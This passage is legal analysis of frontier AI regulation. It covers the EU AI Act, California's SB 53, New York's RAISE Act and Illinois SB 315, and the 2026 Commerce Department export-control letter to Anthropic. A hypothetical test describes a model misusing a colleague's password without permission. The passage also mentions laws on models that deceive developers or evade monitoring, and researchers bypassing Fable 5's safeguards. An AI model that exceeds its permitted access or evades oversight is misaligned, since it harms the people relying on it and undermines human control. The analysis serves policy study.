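If the Commission rejects a developer's rebuttal of the presumption, the developer can challenge that decision in the General Court because it is the addressee. A developer that notifies the Commission without submitting a rebuttal may never receive a decision it can challenge, because the Act applies the presumption automatically. Under the Digital Services Act, by contrast, the Commission normally has to issue a decision to designate a platform, which gave Amazon and Zalando a decision to challenge in court.

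In that lawsuit the developer could also challenge the threshold itself. Its best argument is that, under the Act's own definition, a model far behind the most advanced ones does not have high-impact capabilities, and that a threshold chosen with the models of 2023 in mind no longer identifies the models that do. Article 51 requires the Commission to keep the threshold up to date, and the Commission's plan to review it suggests doubts about it. The exception is also meant for unusual cases, but it becomes routine if tens of models pass the threshold and many are far behind the frontier.

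A challenge to the 10²⁵ threshold itself would probably fail. The legislature chose the number, so judges would ask only whether it is manifestly inappropriate, and the 45 million user threshold passed that test although it fitted the risk poorly. The AI Act is milder in one way because it lets providers rebut the presumption. Critics also disagree about whether the threshold is too high or too low, which makes it harder to call any particular figure plainly wrong. A fixed number also makes it easy to foresee when the rule will apply.

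The developer has a better chance of showing that the Commission handled its evidence badly. The standard is manifest error of assessment, and the Commission must show that it considered everything relevant. A rejection that repeated the computation figure and ignored the score of 40 would be vulnerable, as the titanium dioxide classification was when the experts' opinion failed to mention clumping. But a low score is weak evidence that a model lacks a skill, so the developer would also need to show that it had tried hard to get the model's best performance.

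The developer might argue instead that its model is capable but well behaved. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) weigh against this argument. They require a provider to base its rebuttal on the model's capabilities, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains. Article 52 uses the broader phrase "specific characteristics", which could include a tendency to refuse dangerous requests. The guidelines are not binding, though the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. A court could therefore decide that they interpret the Act too narrowly. In the guidelines' favour, users can often get around a model's refusals, and the Amazon ruling let the EU regulate a capacity for harm whatever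 the company's record.

### Contesting a fine over the "state of the art"

Suppose a developer that never signed the Code tests its model's hacking skills with ten attempts per task and no tools, and the model fails every task. Other leading developers give their models tools and a hundred attempts per task. The Commission concludes that the test did not reflect the state of the art and fines the developer, which asks the General Court to annul the decision.

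The developer would rely on the principle of legal certainty. The Act requires "standardised" protocols, but researchers still disagree about how to test for many dangers, and a company cannot follow a standard that does not exist. Signing the Code is optional, so departing from it cannot by itself be an infringement. The developer would also argue that it was not negligent, because nobody had told it how many attempts were enough.

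The Commission would answer that legal certainty does not require a rule to remove all doubt, as the General Court held in Zalando's case, and that the world's leading AI companies can afford expert advice. Article 55 also requires a company outside the Code to show that its methods are adequate. Ten attempts can easily miss a rare success that a hundred would probably reveal.

In *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997), the Court of Justice considered an EU law that lets a manufacturer escape liability for a defective product if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. The Court held that this refers to the most advanced knowledge accessible when the product went on sale, not the usual practice in the industry. If judges read Article 55 the same way, a developer could not defend a poor test by showing that competitors used the same one, and the Commission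 could not rely on a method that a rival kept secret or that researchers published after the test.

The Commission's case would be weakest if it could not name a better test that existed at the time and explain why it was better. Citing the Code would not be enough, because Article 55 lets developers comply in other ways. The developer in this example would probably lose on that point, but one that had run fifty attempts with most of the usual tools would have a much better chance.

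A developer that loses its case may still have its fine reduced, because Article 101 gives the EU's courts *unlimited jurisdiction* to cancel, reduce or increase these fines. In ordinary review, judges cannot make the technical decision themselves, as the titanium dioxide case showed, but they can use their own judgment when setting the amount of a fine. For example, they could accept that a test was inadequate but cut a fine from €300 million to €30 million because the science was unsettled and the developer had tried to get it right.

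Unlimited jurisdiction covers only the penalty. In *Galp Energía España* (2016), a price-fixing case, the Court of Justice held that judges can't use it to alter the findings that make up the infringement. They review those findings for legality, although *KME Germany* (2011) requires them to examine the law and facts thoroughly and not simply defer to the Commission's discretion. Judges therefore can't use unlimited jurisdiction to declare that a model lacks a dangerous skill, but they can lower the fine because of doubts about the test. They can also raise the fine, so suing is risky for a developer with a weak case.

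### Contesting an order about a model's behaviour

The hardest case for the Commission would start from a propensity test. Suppose its evaluators give a model 200 routine repair jobs and leave a colleague's password where it can access it. In six runs, the model uses the password without permission. The Commission asks the developer to restrict the model until it has fixed the problem.

A developer should be able to challenge an Article 93 request in court without waiting for a fine. The Commission might argue that a "request" isn't binding and that only a later fine can be challenged. But under *IBM v Commission* (1981), a company can challenge any measure with binding legal effects on its interests, and Article 101 allows a fine for ignoring the request. The developer should sue at once, because if it waits for the fine, judges will probably treat the request as final. Businesses that build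 on the model would find it much harder to sue, since the request isn't addressed to them.

The developer's best legal argument comes from the Act's definition of systemic risk, which covers risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Using an exposed password takes no special ability, so the developer would argue that the test did not reveal a systemic risk. The Commission could reply that a model that ignores permissions and can also break into networks is more dangerous than one that only ignores permissions. Help Net Security lists "loss of control" among the large-scale harms that the Commission says these providers must address, and that risk is hard to assess without examining what a model does unprompted.

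The evidence can also be challenged. Six cases in 200 is 3%, but with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 6%. If a rival model misused the password once in 200 runs, the first model would look six times worse. But if both models had the same underlying rate, seven incidents would split at least that unevenly, in either direction, about 12% of the time. Two thousand runs of each model would show whether the difference was real, and would cost little compared with taking a model off the market.

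The Commission needs a "serious and substantiated concern", not proof that the model will cause harm, and courts defer to its technical judgments if those rest on sound evidence. The developer also can't reuse the "intrinsic properties" argument from the titanium dioxide case, because Article 93 doesn't use that phrase. If the Commission had run the test with and without the password, tried several models and explained its choices, it would have a good chance of winning.

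The Commission's position would be weaker if it had withheld the details of its tests. The implementing regulation's rules on access to the file apply to fines, not to measures under Article 93. A developer would have to rely on the EU's Charter, which guarantees a hearing and access to one's file, and on Article 94 of the Act, which as enacted in 2024 gives AI providers the procedural rights in the EU's market surveillance rules. If the Commission had switched off the developer's logs and then refused to show it the prompts, the developer could argue that it had no real chance to respond. This is probably the Commission's weakest point, but it could fix the problem by keeping full transcripts and letting the developer's outside experts read them.

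Proportionality would also require the Commission to explain why a milder step, such as blocking access to stored passwords, would not be enough. A developer can offer such a step during talks with the AI Office, and the Commission may make the offer binding and close the matter. A lawsuit does not suspend the Commission's measure unless a judge orders it, so many developers would settle.

Unlimited jurisdiction does not apply to these measures, so judges could only uphold or annul an order that took a product worth billions off the market, even though they could recalculate a €15 million fine.

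In urgent cases, the implementing regulation lets the Commission act even faster, by blocking a model from the market after only a *prima facie* (first-sight) finding that the provider broke the Act. Articles 92, 93 and 101 do not mention interim measures, whereas the Digital Services Act expressly provides for them. A developer could argue that the Commission has wrongly used an implementing act to give itself a new power, just as it chose the wrong legal form in the platform fee cases, which it lost. The Commission would cite *Camera Care* (1980), in which the Court of Justice found that the Commission had an implied power to order interim measures in competition cases, although the legislation did not mention one. That power covered only urgent and temporary measures to prevent serious harm. Even with such a power, the Commission would need signs that the provider had failed in a duty,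 such as the duty to reduce systemic risks, because a worrying tendency in a model is not itself an infringement.

### Enforcement so far

The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical discussions with providers as the AI Office's "first tool of choice", with formal powers held in reserve. It also reports that most of the relevant providers have signed the Code.

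The European Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported the requests on 26 August. Borak writes that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them, after several hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

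One set of questions covered safety and security, including independent outside evaluations and monitoring after release, according to Mondaq. The other went to companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. The Commission has not named the recipients. Providers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about their Article 55 duties, Mätzler reports. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can do its own evaluation. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls the power to demand information the foundation of the enforcement system, because without it the AI Office can't tell whether providers are meeting their obligations.

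The AI Office called these letters "simple" requests. According to Mondaq, a company need not answer a simple request about AI systems that the AI Office supervises, though it can be fined for a misleading reply. For general-purpose models, Article 101 allows a fine for not complying with a request for information and makes no such distinction. It is therefore unclear whether a provider could challenge one of these letters in court. If it could, the time limit for challenging a letter received on 24 August ran out in early November.

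No fine, corrective measure or court case under these articles appears to have become public by early December 2026, but a case lodged just before then might take several weeks to appear in the EU's Official Journal.

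## Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois also use training computation to decide which AI developers have special duties, but their threshold is ten times the EU's. Each large developer must publish its own plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The laws don't require a regulator to judge whether a particular model is dangerous. Earlier American drafts relied on judgments about a model's capabilities and dangers, but lawmakers dropped most of that wording.

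### From risk to computation

*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the research institute LawAI, compares ways of deciding which models a law should cover. Training computation is the easiest to measure, because a developer can estimate it before training starts and outsiders can verify it. Capability is harder to measure, because good benchmarks for general-purpose models are difficult to build and no one can test a model before it is trained. Risk is the hardest, because the science of safety evaluation is still young.

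The easier a criterion is to measure, the less directly it reflects the danger. Computation is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. A law that measured risk directly could exempt a highly capable model that was demonstrably safe, but a law that uses a computation threshold can't.

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, defined the models it covered in two ways. One definition covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters that showed, or that someone could easily modify to show, "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security". Examples of such tasks included helping non-experts make biological weapons and evading human control through deception. The other covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were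 mainly biological sequences.

The short definition determined who had to report to the government until the Department of Commerce wrote more detailed conditions. A company could apply it with simple arithmetic, whereas the long definition would have required it to guess what counted as a "high" level of performance and an "easy" modification.

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the most powerful models, went through a similar change. The version that the state Senate passed in May covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, as well as models trained with less if their developers could reasonably expect them to match, on common benchmarks, a model trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. After critics complained that the bill would stifle innovation, the Assembly replaced the benchmark clause with a minimum training cost. The final version covered a new model only if its training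 used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million.

The capability clause widened coverage, while the cost clause narrowed it. The May version would have covered a model trained in 2028 with 4 × 10²⁵ operations that does as well as a 2024 model trained with 10²⁶, and another trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations for only $60 million. The final version would have covered neither. The capability clause would also have given developers more to dispute, including which benchmarks were "common" and what a reasonable developer expected.

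Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. California's next attempt, SB 53, became law a year later and defines a frontier model by the 10²⁶ figure alone, with no cost floor or capability clause. The Act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), also requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, aiming for definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. California's legislature has in effect adopted the view that objective criteria are better, at least for deciding whom the law covers.

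The department can only recommend changes, whereas the final SB 1047 would have let a state agency set a new computation figure. Because the legislature keeps the decision, a developer has no agency choice to challenge, but the figure may go out of date. The LawAI paper describes how American export controls in the 1990s defined supercomputers by processing speed, and how the government had to keep raising the limit until the measure became useless.

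Having an agency update a definition carries its own legal risk. In 2010 the US Department of Energy decided that a "small electric motor" could have up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers argued that a motor above 1 horsepower was not small, and lost in 2011 because courts then deferred to agencies. Since *Loper Bright*, judges would probably choose between the two readings themselves, according to the LawAI paper. A federal agency that revised the meaning of "frontier model" without express permission from Congress would face the same argument.

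### What the three laws require

New York's legislature passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025 and amended it in 2026 to bring it closer to California's SB 53. Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that the three laws have nearly identical definitions and requirements, so SB 53 illustrates the design they share.

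SB 53 has two triggers. A "frontier developer" has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A "large frontier developer" also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about each new model and report critical safety incidents. A large one must also:

- publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what it does when a model crosses one, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally
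- comply with the framework, review it every year, and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days
- summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, and their results, when it releases a new model
- send the state a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months

Even the computation threshold is unclear in one respect. SB 53 counts the original training run and later fine-tuning but does not mention computation used to generate synthetic training data, which the EU counts. A company could train a small model on the outputs of a much larger one and argue that the small model falls below the threshold.

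The laws differ mainly in their dates, deadlines, audits and penalties. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) and the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) describe the Illinois law's terms.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 (frameworks and audits from January 2028) |
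| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Only the state attorney general can seek these penalties. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, New York and Illinois expressly bar private lawsuits, and California lets employees sue over retaliation for reporting dangers.

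The penalties are small relative to the companies' revenue. A developer with $40 billion in revenue risks $1 million per violation in California, or 0.0025% of its revenue, while the EU could fine it 3%. A serious constitutional challenge would probably cost more than $1 million, so the developer has little reason to bring one unless it objects to the duties themselves.

### Promises that bind the developer

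In the second Chrysler case, the government lost because the car maker could not have known where the laboratory would put the metal block. SB 53 largely avoids this problem because the developer writes the procedure. If the developer promises in its framework to make a hundred attempts per task with a standard set of tools, it can hardly claim that it had no notice of that number. Since no agency picks the test or the score, a court also has no agency choice to review as arbitrary.

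American privacy law already works in a similar way. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) generally does not tell companies what to promise in their privacy policies, but it can act against those that break their promises. AEI defends this approach for AI, arguing that the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

The drawback is that the developer chooses the standard. One company might promise not to release any model that scores above 50 on a named cyber evaluation until it has added certain safeguards. If a model scores 52 and the company releases it without those safeguards, the attorney general has an easy case. Another company might promise to "assess cyber risks with suitable methods and apply proportionate safeguards", and almost nothing it does would clearly break that promise. The law therefore exposes the more precise company to more liability. Caveats would protect the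 developer that wrote them, as they protected the agency in the e-cigarette litigation.

In contract cases, judges often read an ambiguous term against the party that wrote it. An attorney general could urge courts to read vague promises in a developer's framework the same way. But judges also tend to read laws that impose penalties in the defendant's favour when the meaning is doubtful, and it is unclear which approach they would take.

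California could also argue that a framework full of generalities is not a "compliant document", because SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the developer defines its thresholds. The developer could then raise the fair notice objection again, because the Act does not specify how much detail is enough. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make in implementing the law.

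A developer can also change its promise. If its new model scores 55, it may raise its threshold from 50 to 60 before release and publish a justification. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about the developer's risks and its compliance, but does not require the justification to be good. Publicity may still discourage such changes, since journalists and rivals can compare the two versions.

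Illinois adds a requirement that outside auditors assess each year whether a large developer has complied with the law's framework requirements. The developer must keep the audit report for the life of the model plus five years. The law firm Cooley (2026) describes this as a move from documenting safety processes to demonstrating that they work. However, an auditor may find it hard to fail a developer for lax thresholds, because the developer is free to choose them. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required audits of developers' compliance with their own protocols from 2030, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but the enacted law does not require them.

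This design makes the difference between capabilities and propensities matter less in court. A developer that promises to limit unprompted break-ins to one in 1,000 runs is as firmly bound as one that promises to limit a hacking score. SB 53 still pushes frameworks towards capabilities, because the thresholds it mentions are for "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". It addresses propensities mainly by requiring frameworks to cover models that get round oversight during internal use.

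### Terms that remain open

Some duties depend on the wording of the statute, so developers can't write every standard themselves. Courts are fairly tolerant of vague wording in economic laws with civil penalties, but a developer could still challenge several of SB 53's terms as vague.

The Act defines "catastrophic risk" as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control.

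A developer would argue that only the casualty and damage figures are precise. If it estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance that its model will help someone kill 100 people, nothing in the Act settles whether that chance is "material". The meaning of "incident" is also unclear. If a model stole $10 million from each of 200 companies in a week, the losses would total $2 billion, but the developer could count 200 separate incidents.

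California would answer that lawyers and judges have long used words like "foreseeable" and "material", and that computation and revenue determine whether a company must publish a framework, regardless of its level of risk. This is a good answer for the framework duty, but a weaker one when a fine depends on what such a word means, as it does for an unreported incident.

Read literally, California's clause on a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" could cover a model that refuses a user's order because the developer trained it to, or one that keeps going for a few seconds after being told to stop. The clause depends on what a model does, not on whether it has a mind, although The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* jokes that the legislators were worried about "semi-sentient" models. California's best reply is that the clause applies only if the evasion could contribute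 to mass casualties or $1 billion in damage, which excludes everyday disobedience. A court would probably accept this argument.

SB 53 comes closest to regulating a propensity in its definition of a critical safety incident. One type occurs when a model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. It counts only if it happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit deception and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". A single event is enough, so nobody has to prove a rate, and arguments about sample size and false alarms are mostly irrelevant.

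The developer still has to decide whether the model deceived anyone or just made a mistake, and whether the event reveals a higher risk. The R Street Institute, a think tank, includes the RAISE Act in its list of ten kinds of bad AI law and criticizes "unclear reporting requirements" in such laws generally (R Street Institute). But a developer in doubt can report the event, and this carries little risk because California exempts these reports from its public records law.

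Developers may not make *"materially false or misleading" statements* about catastrophic risk. Securities law has used the same concept for decades. In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), a drug company had played down reports that its cold remedy destroyed some users' sense of smell, and argued that there were too few reports to be statistically significant. The Supreme Court unanimously held that information can be material without being statistically significant. By analogy, a developer that knew of three serious unprompted break-ins by its model could not safely announce that the model "shows no such tendency" just because three is a small number.

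SB 53 protects statements only if they were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest but careless claim is not protected. For example, a company might announce, after ten attempts without tools, that its model cannot help attackers, and an outside team might then succeed with a better test. The company may have believed its claim, but a court could find the belief unreasonable. If the company had written that the model solved no tasks in ten attempts without tools, the statement would still be true. This supports the claim about objective criteria, because a developer is safer reporting a measurement than a conclusion about what its model can or will do.

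### "Reasonable care" and "unreasonable risk"

SB 1047 would have gone much further than SB 53. It would have required developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent their models from posing "unreasonable risks" of critical harm, and barred them from releasing a model that posed such a risk.

Opponents could argue that these words mean little without experience. Drivers know roughly what reasonable care involves because courts have judged millions of accidents. No AI model had caused a catastrophe, and a jury considering the first one would judge with hindsight. But ordinary negligence law already imposes a duty of reasonable care on new and dangerous activities. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), the Supreme Court upheld even a criminal ban on unreasonable restraints of trade, reasoning that people must often judge matters of degree at their own risk. SB 1047 would probably have survived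 a vagueness challenge, though a ban on releasing models would have raised harder questions under the First Amendment.

No court considered the point, because Newsom vetoed the bill. According to *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), published by the industry association CCIA, he objected that the bill was too broad and not appropriately risk-based. If anything, he wanted the law to pay closer attention to risk, the hardest of the three to measure, rather than adopt more measurable criteria.

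The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature first passed would also have barred the release of models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The amendments that aligned the Act with California's law apparently removed this ban. In both states, the stricter wording was dropped through political bargaining, so its removal is poor evidence of how judges would have treated it.

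### Lawsuits against state AI laws

Colorado's 2024 AI Act imposed a duty of reasonable care on developers of "high-risk" systems, requiring them to protect consumers from "known or reasonably foreseeable risks" of algorithmic discrimination, as quoted in National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026). xAI sued in April 2026, before the Act took effect. It argued that the Act was vague because it left key terms for the attorney general to define later, according to Cahill's *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026). This argument was overstated, because the Act defined "high-risk" systems and "algorithmic discrimination". It was stronger for "historical discrimination", which the Act mentioned in an exemption.

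The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, the first time the federal government had tried to invalidate a state AI law, according to Tech Times' *Colorado's AI Anti-Discrimination Law Is Dead Before It Ever Took Effect* (2026). The department argued mainly that the Act forced companies to consider race and sex, violating the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. That argument would not work against the three frontier laws, which concern catastrophes and do not regulate how systems treat different groups.

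Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux* (2026) explains that xAI and the state had agreed to the order a magistrate judge issued on 27 April, which some reports described as blocking the law. Colorado promised not to enforce the Act until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction, and xAI could wait to make that request until the state had finished its rules. The judge did not rule on vagueness or any other claim.

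The agreement also covers rules under Colorado's replacement law, so the dispute may not be over. The law takes effect in January 2027, and the attorney general scheduled a hearing on the proposed rules for 26 October (Mills 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). But the new law drops the duty of care, so the court may never have to decide whether that duty was too vague.

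No lawsuit against SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315 appears to have become public by early December 2026. In August, KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) described federal challenges to state AI laws as a possibility, and an executive order of December 2025 directs the attorney general to bring such challenges. The government would have difficulty arguing that the frontier laws improperly regulate business in other states, as xAI argued against Colorado. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a similar attack on California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although farmers elsewhere raised nearly all the pork sold in California.

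The most promising challenge would be a compelled-speech claim. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, and a developer could argue, citing the Ninth Circuit's climate ruling, that this forces it to make predictions. California could reply that the developer writes the framework in its own words and only reports what it did and found. The requirement to report incidents confidentially would be easier to defend because it does not make the company speak to the public.

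### What federal pre-emption would change

Congress could end the argument by displacing the state laws. According to Commonplace's *The Patchwork Myth*, the Senate voted 99–1 against doing so in 2025, and a later attempt to attach the measure to the annual defence bill also failed. The executive order of December 2025 could not displace the state laws by itself, because a president cannot cancel a state law without authority from Congress or the Constitution.

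The most detailed proposal is the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. It would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. It would also require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Mondaq's *Congress And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI* (2026) concludes that many existing state laws would remain.

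That clause is clearly aimed at the three frontier laws, but lawyers would still dispute its exact scope. A duty to publish a framework before training a model relates to development, but California's duty to publish a report when releasing a model arguably relates to deployment. A state could also try to rewrite its law to regulate the use of AI systems.

Politicians disagree about whether federal law should replace state rules or build on them. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker wants Congress to build on state laws (CBS News, *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*). The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wants a single federal statute that overrides them (Londono 2026, *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*). Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, objects to a three-year ban because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal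 Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Democrats won control of the next Congress in November, but any bill will still have to survive a presidential veto (Londono 2026, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity*).

In anticipation of a federal law, California, New York and Illinois all let developers meet some duties by complying with equivalent federal standards, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). In California, this applies to incident reports. If a developer chooses a federal standard that the state has approved, breaching that standard also violates state law.

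A federal law could make the rules easier to challenge in one respect. Obernolte and Trahan's draft would have the federal government license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers, according to DLA Piper (2026). If an agency decided which auditors were competent, or which tests they should use, its reasons would have to survive arbitrary-and-capricious review.

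## US federal action on particular models in 2026

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced two AI models off the market by sending a letter to their developer, Anthropic, although no published rule set a test that the models had failed. The Defense Department had already shut Anthropic out of its contracts, and officials said this was because they did not trust the company. In August the White House finished setting up a process for reviewing new models before release, but it has kept the criteria secret. Courts have less power to review such actions than to review car or e-cigarette rules, because Congress has exempted much national security work from ordinary judicial review.

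### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems.

On the evening of 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce. Export law lets Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security tell one company, privately and in writing, that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of export. Commerce has often used these "is informed" letters to restrict sales of chips to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* reports that this one required a licence for

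- sending either model out of the United States, or from one foreign country to another
- transferring it within a foreign country
- releasing it to a foreign national inside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff.

The requirement would last until the bureau revised or withdrew it. Bloomberg reported that the letter threatened criminal penalties, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

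In the letter, Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use or obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details and that officials had described their evidence only verbally. A source familiar with the company said it had 90 minutes to comply and had received no earlier warning of a national security threat (Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026)).

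According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and obtained information about software flaws. The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious this was. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said Anthropic had refused the administration's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the finding minor and said several weaker models on sale could produce the same information.

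Comparing models in this way is sensible, but Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and it covers only what the researchers obtained. Officials could reply that a more persistent user might have got something worse. The government has not published its own evaluation, so outsiders cannot settle the question.

The order applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, while reserving the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). He withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

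By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests. If the filter blocked exactly 99%, someone who made a hundred independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says what gets through is too vague to help an attacker. It also says the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Commerce's own testing body, found both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

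### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce had the power it claimed only if letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States is an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a user who types a question and reads the answer receives neither, because they never see the model's weights or code. Commerce said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

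Commerce would most likely respond that a foreign laboratory could copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, a process called distillation. Anthropic has itself warned that this happens. But the deemed export rule excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though an expert can laboriously work back from it to the source code. According to the essay, there is no reason to treat distillation differently.

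*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes another possible legal basis. The export control rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, so an answer that helped someone build a controlled hacking tool might itself be technology. That could justify a control on such answers, but to justify a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop them. Rozenshtein also notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover remote access.

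The ban also went beyond the regulation that the letter cited. That regulation concerns military intelligence in a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the ban covered people elsewhere, such as a nurse in Canada. The letter also relied on a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies. This section is the government's strongest legal basis because it expressly mentions informing a person that a licence is required. Four members of Congress from both parties asked whether Commerce had first followed the Act's interagency and public notice process for identifying such technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)).

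Lawyers disagree about the strength of the government's legal case. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, finds it persuasive, reasoning that the cautious course is to stop the export first and argue about the technical merits later. Rozenshtein calls the legal framework plausible but the letter "standardless". The Harvard essay describes the legal backing as novel and uncertain. Just Security accepts that Commerce may send such letters but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

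### Why a court could do little about it

A company that thinks an agency has misread the law or ignored the evidence normally sues under the Administrative Procedure Act. The Export Control Reform Act removes that option by exempting Commerce's actions under it from the provisions on rulemaking, hearings and judicial review, including arbitrary-and-capricious review. In *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2021), a group of states challenged a decision to move files for 3D-printed guns to Commerce's more lenient export rules. The Ninth Circuit held that Congress had expressly barred judicial review of that decision.

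The exemption is useful because Commerce may need to stop a shipment before it leaves port, and a public comment period would give the buyer warning and time to buy sooner. But the exemption applies no matter how large the domestic effect is, and in June it covered a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Donohue (2026), in *The National Security Administrative State*, notes that far more agencies now deal with national security than when Congress passed the Administrative Procedure Act with its exceptions for military and foreign affairs.

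Three kinds of claim remain, and none of them lets a judge ask whether the agency's reasons were good.

Courts can still stop an agency that acts entirely outside its statutory authority. In *Federal Express v. Department of Commerce* (2022), the D.C. Circuit heard such a claim under the Export Control Reform Act despite the exemption, and rejected it. The Supreme Court made these claims harder to win in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025) by requiring challengers to show that the agency defied a specific statutory prohibition, not just that it misread the law. *Loper Bright* does not directly help challengers either, because it interpreted the Administrative Procedure Act. The argument that a chat is not a "release" would be strong in an ordinary case, but might fail here because it is only a dispute about interpretation.

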